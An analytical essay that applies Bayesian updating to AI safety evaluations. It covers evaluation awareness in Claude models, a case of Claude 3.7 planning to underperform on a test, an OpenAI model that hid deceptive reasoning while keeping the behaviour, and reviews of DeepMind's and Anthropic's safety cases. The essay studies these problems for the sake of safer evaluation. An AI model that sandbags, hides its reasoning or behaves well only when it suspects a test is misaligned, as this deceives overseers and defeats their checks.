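Recognising a test can change what a model does. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce written reasoning in which the earlier Claude 3.7 planned to do worse than it could on a test, concluded that the exercise was probably checking its ethics, and then answered correctly. In that case, the reasoning showed both the suspicion and its effect.

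Researchers can't count on a model to mention in writing that it suspects a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its 2026 behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of the transcripts, the model suspected a test but didn't mention it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for the later Mythos 5 again describes the model's awareness of being tested as significant and not always put into words.

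Counting a model's written remarks about being tested is also an unreliable way to compare models. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

The company can't use the 29% directly in its calculation. If an unsafe agent had a 29% chance of recognising the whole test, a reported pass would give a probability of safety of 0.70. If it had that chance of recognising each job separately, the probability of safety would be 0.79. Both figures also assume that suspicion always leads to good behaviour and that the agent is never suspicious in real jobs. An agent that suspected a test just as often in real jobs would behave well in those jobs too. Evaluators therefore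 need to know how much more often a model suspects a test during tests than in ordinary use, and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

Researchers can address the second question by suppressing the internal activity associated with suspicion and running the test again, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. If the model then behaves worse, some of its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. However, suppressing the activity may also disturb the model in other ways, and these could explain the change in behaviour.

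### What a transcript can reveal

Suppose the engineers have read every log and are certain that the agent passed. In one log, the agent wrote that the job looked like a test. This gives the engineers no reason to doubt the pass, so y stays at 1, but it affects x, the probability that a model that truly passed is safe.

An example with 2,000 models, half of them safe, shows by how much. Every model has a 50% chance of recognising the test. Safe models behave the same whether or not they recognise it, while unsafe models always pass when they do. The example assumes for now that models always write down any suspicion that they are being tested.

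| | Safe | Unsafe | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed and recognised the test | 450 | 500 | 0.47 |
| Passed without recognising it | 450 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Failed | 100 | 450 | 0.18 |

Across all the passes, x is 0.62. It falls to 0.47 if the transcript contains a remark about being tested and rises to 0.90 if it doesn't, so the company can recover the test's original strength by reading what the models wrote.

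Reading transcripts for remarks about being tested works only if models that recognise the test always say so. If half of them say nothing, 675 safe models and 300 unsafe ones pass without a remark, and a clean transcript gives a 0.69 probability that the model is safe, instead of 0.90. If models never write down their suspicions, the probability is 0.62, the same as without looking for remarks.

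A company that had never considered that the model might recognise the test would still use x = 0.9, and it could not tell from Jeffrey's rule that rigidity had failed.

### Weisberg's argument against rigid updating

In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that this is a general failing of Jeffrey's rule and of ordinary conditioning. For example, someone sees a jelly bean that looks red and becomes fairly sure it is red. She then learns that the room has red lighting. A white bean would have looked the same, so she should become less sure.

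The colour of the light had no bearing on the colour of the bean before she looked, but it should now that she has. Brian Miller, another philosopher, explains that rigidity prevents this because updating on one of two unrelated statements can't create a negative correlation between them. If she uses Jeffrey's rule to raise the probability that the bean is red, the light remains irrelevant to the bean's colour, and learning about it afterwards can't lower her confidence.

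The company's log reader can produce the same problem. Suppose it works perfectly on 90% of models and prints "pass" or "fail" at random on the other 10%, so its overall accuracy is 95%. Before the report, the log reader is no more likely to be broken for passing models than for failing ones. The table compares the correct probabilities after a reported pass with the probabilities we get by applying Jeffrey's rule to pass and fail alone.

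| | Before the report | Correct after a reported pass | Jeffrey's rule on pass and fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass, log reader working | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| True pass, log reader broken | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| True fail, log reader working | 0.45 | 0 | 0.045 |
| True fail, log reader broken | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Both methods put the probability of a true pass at 0.95 and the probability of safety at 0.86. They differ once an engineer discovers that the log reader was broken on this model. In the correct column, a true pass and a true fail are then equally likely, so the company should return to its original 0.5 for safety. In the last column, the probability of a true pass stays at 0.95 despite the fault.

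Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to categories for which rigidity clearly fails. In the log reader example, if the model is failing, the chance that the log reader is broken was 10% before the report. After a reported pass, that chance is 100%, because a working log reader would have reported a fail. The categories "pass" and "fail" are therefore too coarse. If the company applies Jeffrey's rule to all four rows, with the correct new probability for each, it gets the right answer when it learns about the fault.

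Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that the example is a problem for the rule. Miller replies that conditioning is only part of a Bayesian account of learning from experience. Something else has to determine the new probabilities that go into the rule, and that step need not keep unrelated statements unrelated. According to *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean*, Weisberg's example doesn't make the rule useless, but where its inputs come from remains an open question. This matters to the company because it now has to supply four probabilities instead of one.

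The same fix works for evaluation awareness. The company can divide passes into those where the model recognised the test and those where it didn't. Suppose a reviewer is certain that the model passed and thinks there is a 30% chance that it recognised the test. With the shares from the table of 2,000 models, Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.47 + 0.7 × 0.90, or 0.77, that the model is safe.

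Other philosophers prefer to change the updating rule. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, argues that neither form of conditioning specifies how to update when what someone should learn from an experience depends on which theory is true. In the jelly bean example, the experience supports "the bean is red" only on the theory that the lighting is normal. Gallow proposes a rule that includes ordinary conditioning as a special case.

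Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, objects to rigidity for a related reason. Two people toss a coin each. If you only read on a sign that at least one coin landed heads, the probability that both did is 1/3. If you see one of the coins land heads but can't tell whose it is, and the other is hidden, the probability is 1/2. The probability therefore depends on how you learned that at least one coin landed heads. Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, averages over the things you might have observed, weighted by how likely you are to have observed each.

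His rule has the same form as Jeffrey's, with categories that describe what the observation showed. Like Jeffrey, he doubts that anyone could describe the circumstances fully enough to use ordinary conditioning instead. In practice, the two approaches require much the same of a safety evaluator, who has to ask how the model passed as well as whether it did.

Wagner's repair seems sufficient whenever the company can list the ways a pass might mislead. The list can't include a problem nobody has thought of, so if an engineer finds one in the logs, the company still has to reconsider x directly.

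### Trying again until the model passes

A pass can also lose its value as evidence of safety when developers select the model for passing. They test many versions during training, change the training when a version does badly, and release a version that does well, so the released model will have passed whether or not it is safe.

Suppose the company has ten versions of its agent that are either all safe or all unsafe, because they share whatever makes them so. Each unsafe version passes with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of the ten passes is

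$$1-0.9^{10}=0.65$$

If the versions are safe, at least one is almost certain to pass. A committee that hears only "we have a version that passed" should therefore put the probability of safety at 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 0.61. If the company had made only one version, a definite pass on the same tests, graded the same way, would have justified 0.90.

If the company tests the versions in turn, the probability of safety depends on how many fail before one passes. If the first version passes, the probability is 0.90. If the first fails and the second passes, it is 0.5, because the two results cancel. After two failures and a pass, it is 0.1. The figure of 0.61 averages these cases for someone who doesn't know which one occurred, so the committee should ask for every result.

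Repeated attempts would not weaken the evidence from a pass if each version instead had its own independent 50% chance of being safe. The first version to pass would then be safe with probability 0.90, however many had failed before it. This assumption might suit ten agents built separately by different teams, but it is less plausible for ten snapshots of one training run.

Usually a company tries to fix a model that fails. In the running example, a model that has certainly failed is safe with probability 0.1. Suppose the company retrains it until it passes, and let g be the probability that retraining an unsafe model really makes it safe. Otherwise the model has only learned to pass these particular jobs. The probability of safety is then

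$$0.1+0.9g$$

With g = 0.5 this is 0.55. To be as reassuring as a model that passed first time, the retrained model needs a g of about 0.89. The company can't estimate g from the final pass, because every retrained model eventually passes.

A model can be selected for passing a test without intending to deceive anyone. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to keep evolving digital organisms from reproducing quickly by checking their reproduction rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce quickly everywhere except in those episodes. Similarly, some weeds came to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. Kovařík and colleagues also cite an OpenAI model that researchers penalised for showing deceptive reasoning. It eventually learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour.

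A developer can preserve a test's value as evidence by not using it to train the model or to choose a version. If the version selected from the ten then passed an independent test as good as the first, the probability that it is safe would rise from 0.61 to 0.93. But the developer can use the test this way only once, because if the model fails and the developer retrains it in response, the test becomes part of the selection.

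### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

One response to evaluation awareness is to argue that a model couldn't carry out a deception even if it tried. Google DeepMind argued this about Gemini 2.5 Pro in a public safety case on scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer doesn't share. It claimed that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

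The structure is sensible because DeepMind only needs the model to lack one of the two abilities. If it were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked awareness, it could be at least 90% sure that the model lacked at least one of them. If the two doubts were independent, the figure would be 99%. However, they may share a cause, because a model that deliberately underperformed could do badly on both sets of tests. The awareness tests can't rule out deliberate underperformance on their own, since a model that recognised them might underperform on them too.

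*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers judged how strongly the test results favoured each claim, but gave verbal ratings instead of likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. In the company's terms, y could be quite high while x was not much above the prior. The reviewers also noted that DeepMind had provided no proof that the model wasn't underperforming.

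They also questioned the other half of the argument, that a model lacking stealth is safe. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither event involved stealth. If a model could cause similar damage through a single accepted change, even conclusive evidence that it lacked stealth would not show that it was safe.

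The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers chose for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can miss a dangerous change, but not how often an employee who meant harm would get one past them.

DeepMind acknowledged several important weaknesses in its own safety case, but held that the conclusion would stand in the near future. The reviewers objected that it hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research. If it was purely research, some of their criticisms would matter much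 less.

### Anthropic's argument for Mythos Preview

Besides behavioural tests, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview considers experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and the model's capacity to keep secrets and reason out of sight. It also has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

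Evidence of this kind can help even if the final model recognises every test. For example, a developer can argue that a deceptive model would have made revealing mistakes earlier in training, before it became good at hiding. Suppose 80% of unsafe models would have made such mistakes and no safe model would appear to. Finding none then multiplies the odds of safety by five and raises the company's probability of safety from 0.61 to 0.89. The argument is much weaker if the developer trained away each mistake as it appeared, because the absence of mistakes would then be partly the result of selection.

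Transformer reports that Anthropic found errors and limitations in its training, monitoring and evaluation, and acknowledged "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models." In a version dated 10 April, three days after the first, Anthropic clarified that some of its risk statements covered only failures similar to those it had identified in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that it had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system.

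In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a misaligned model would pass all the evaluations by using fairly simple strategies, provided it settled on them during training without anyone noticing. He still accepts Anthropic's view of this particular model. These positions are compatible because a low detection rate makes a pass weak evidence of safety, but someone who already thinks a model is very unlikely to have learned such a strategy can remain confident in it, mostly on the basis of that prior and evidence from outside the tests.

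Anthropic's experience also suggests that some of that evidence can come from monitoring a model during real work. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that long-running tasks on networked systems, which worried it most, were hard to examine in a short period. Monitoring real work removes the need to make a test look real, though a model may still behave differently if it knows that someone is watching.
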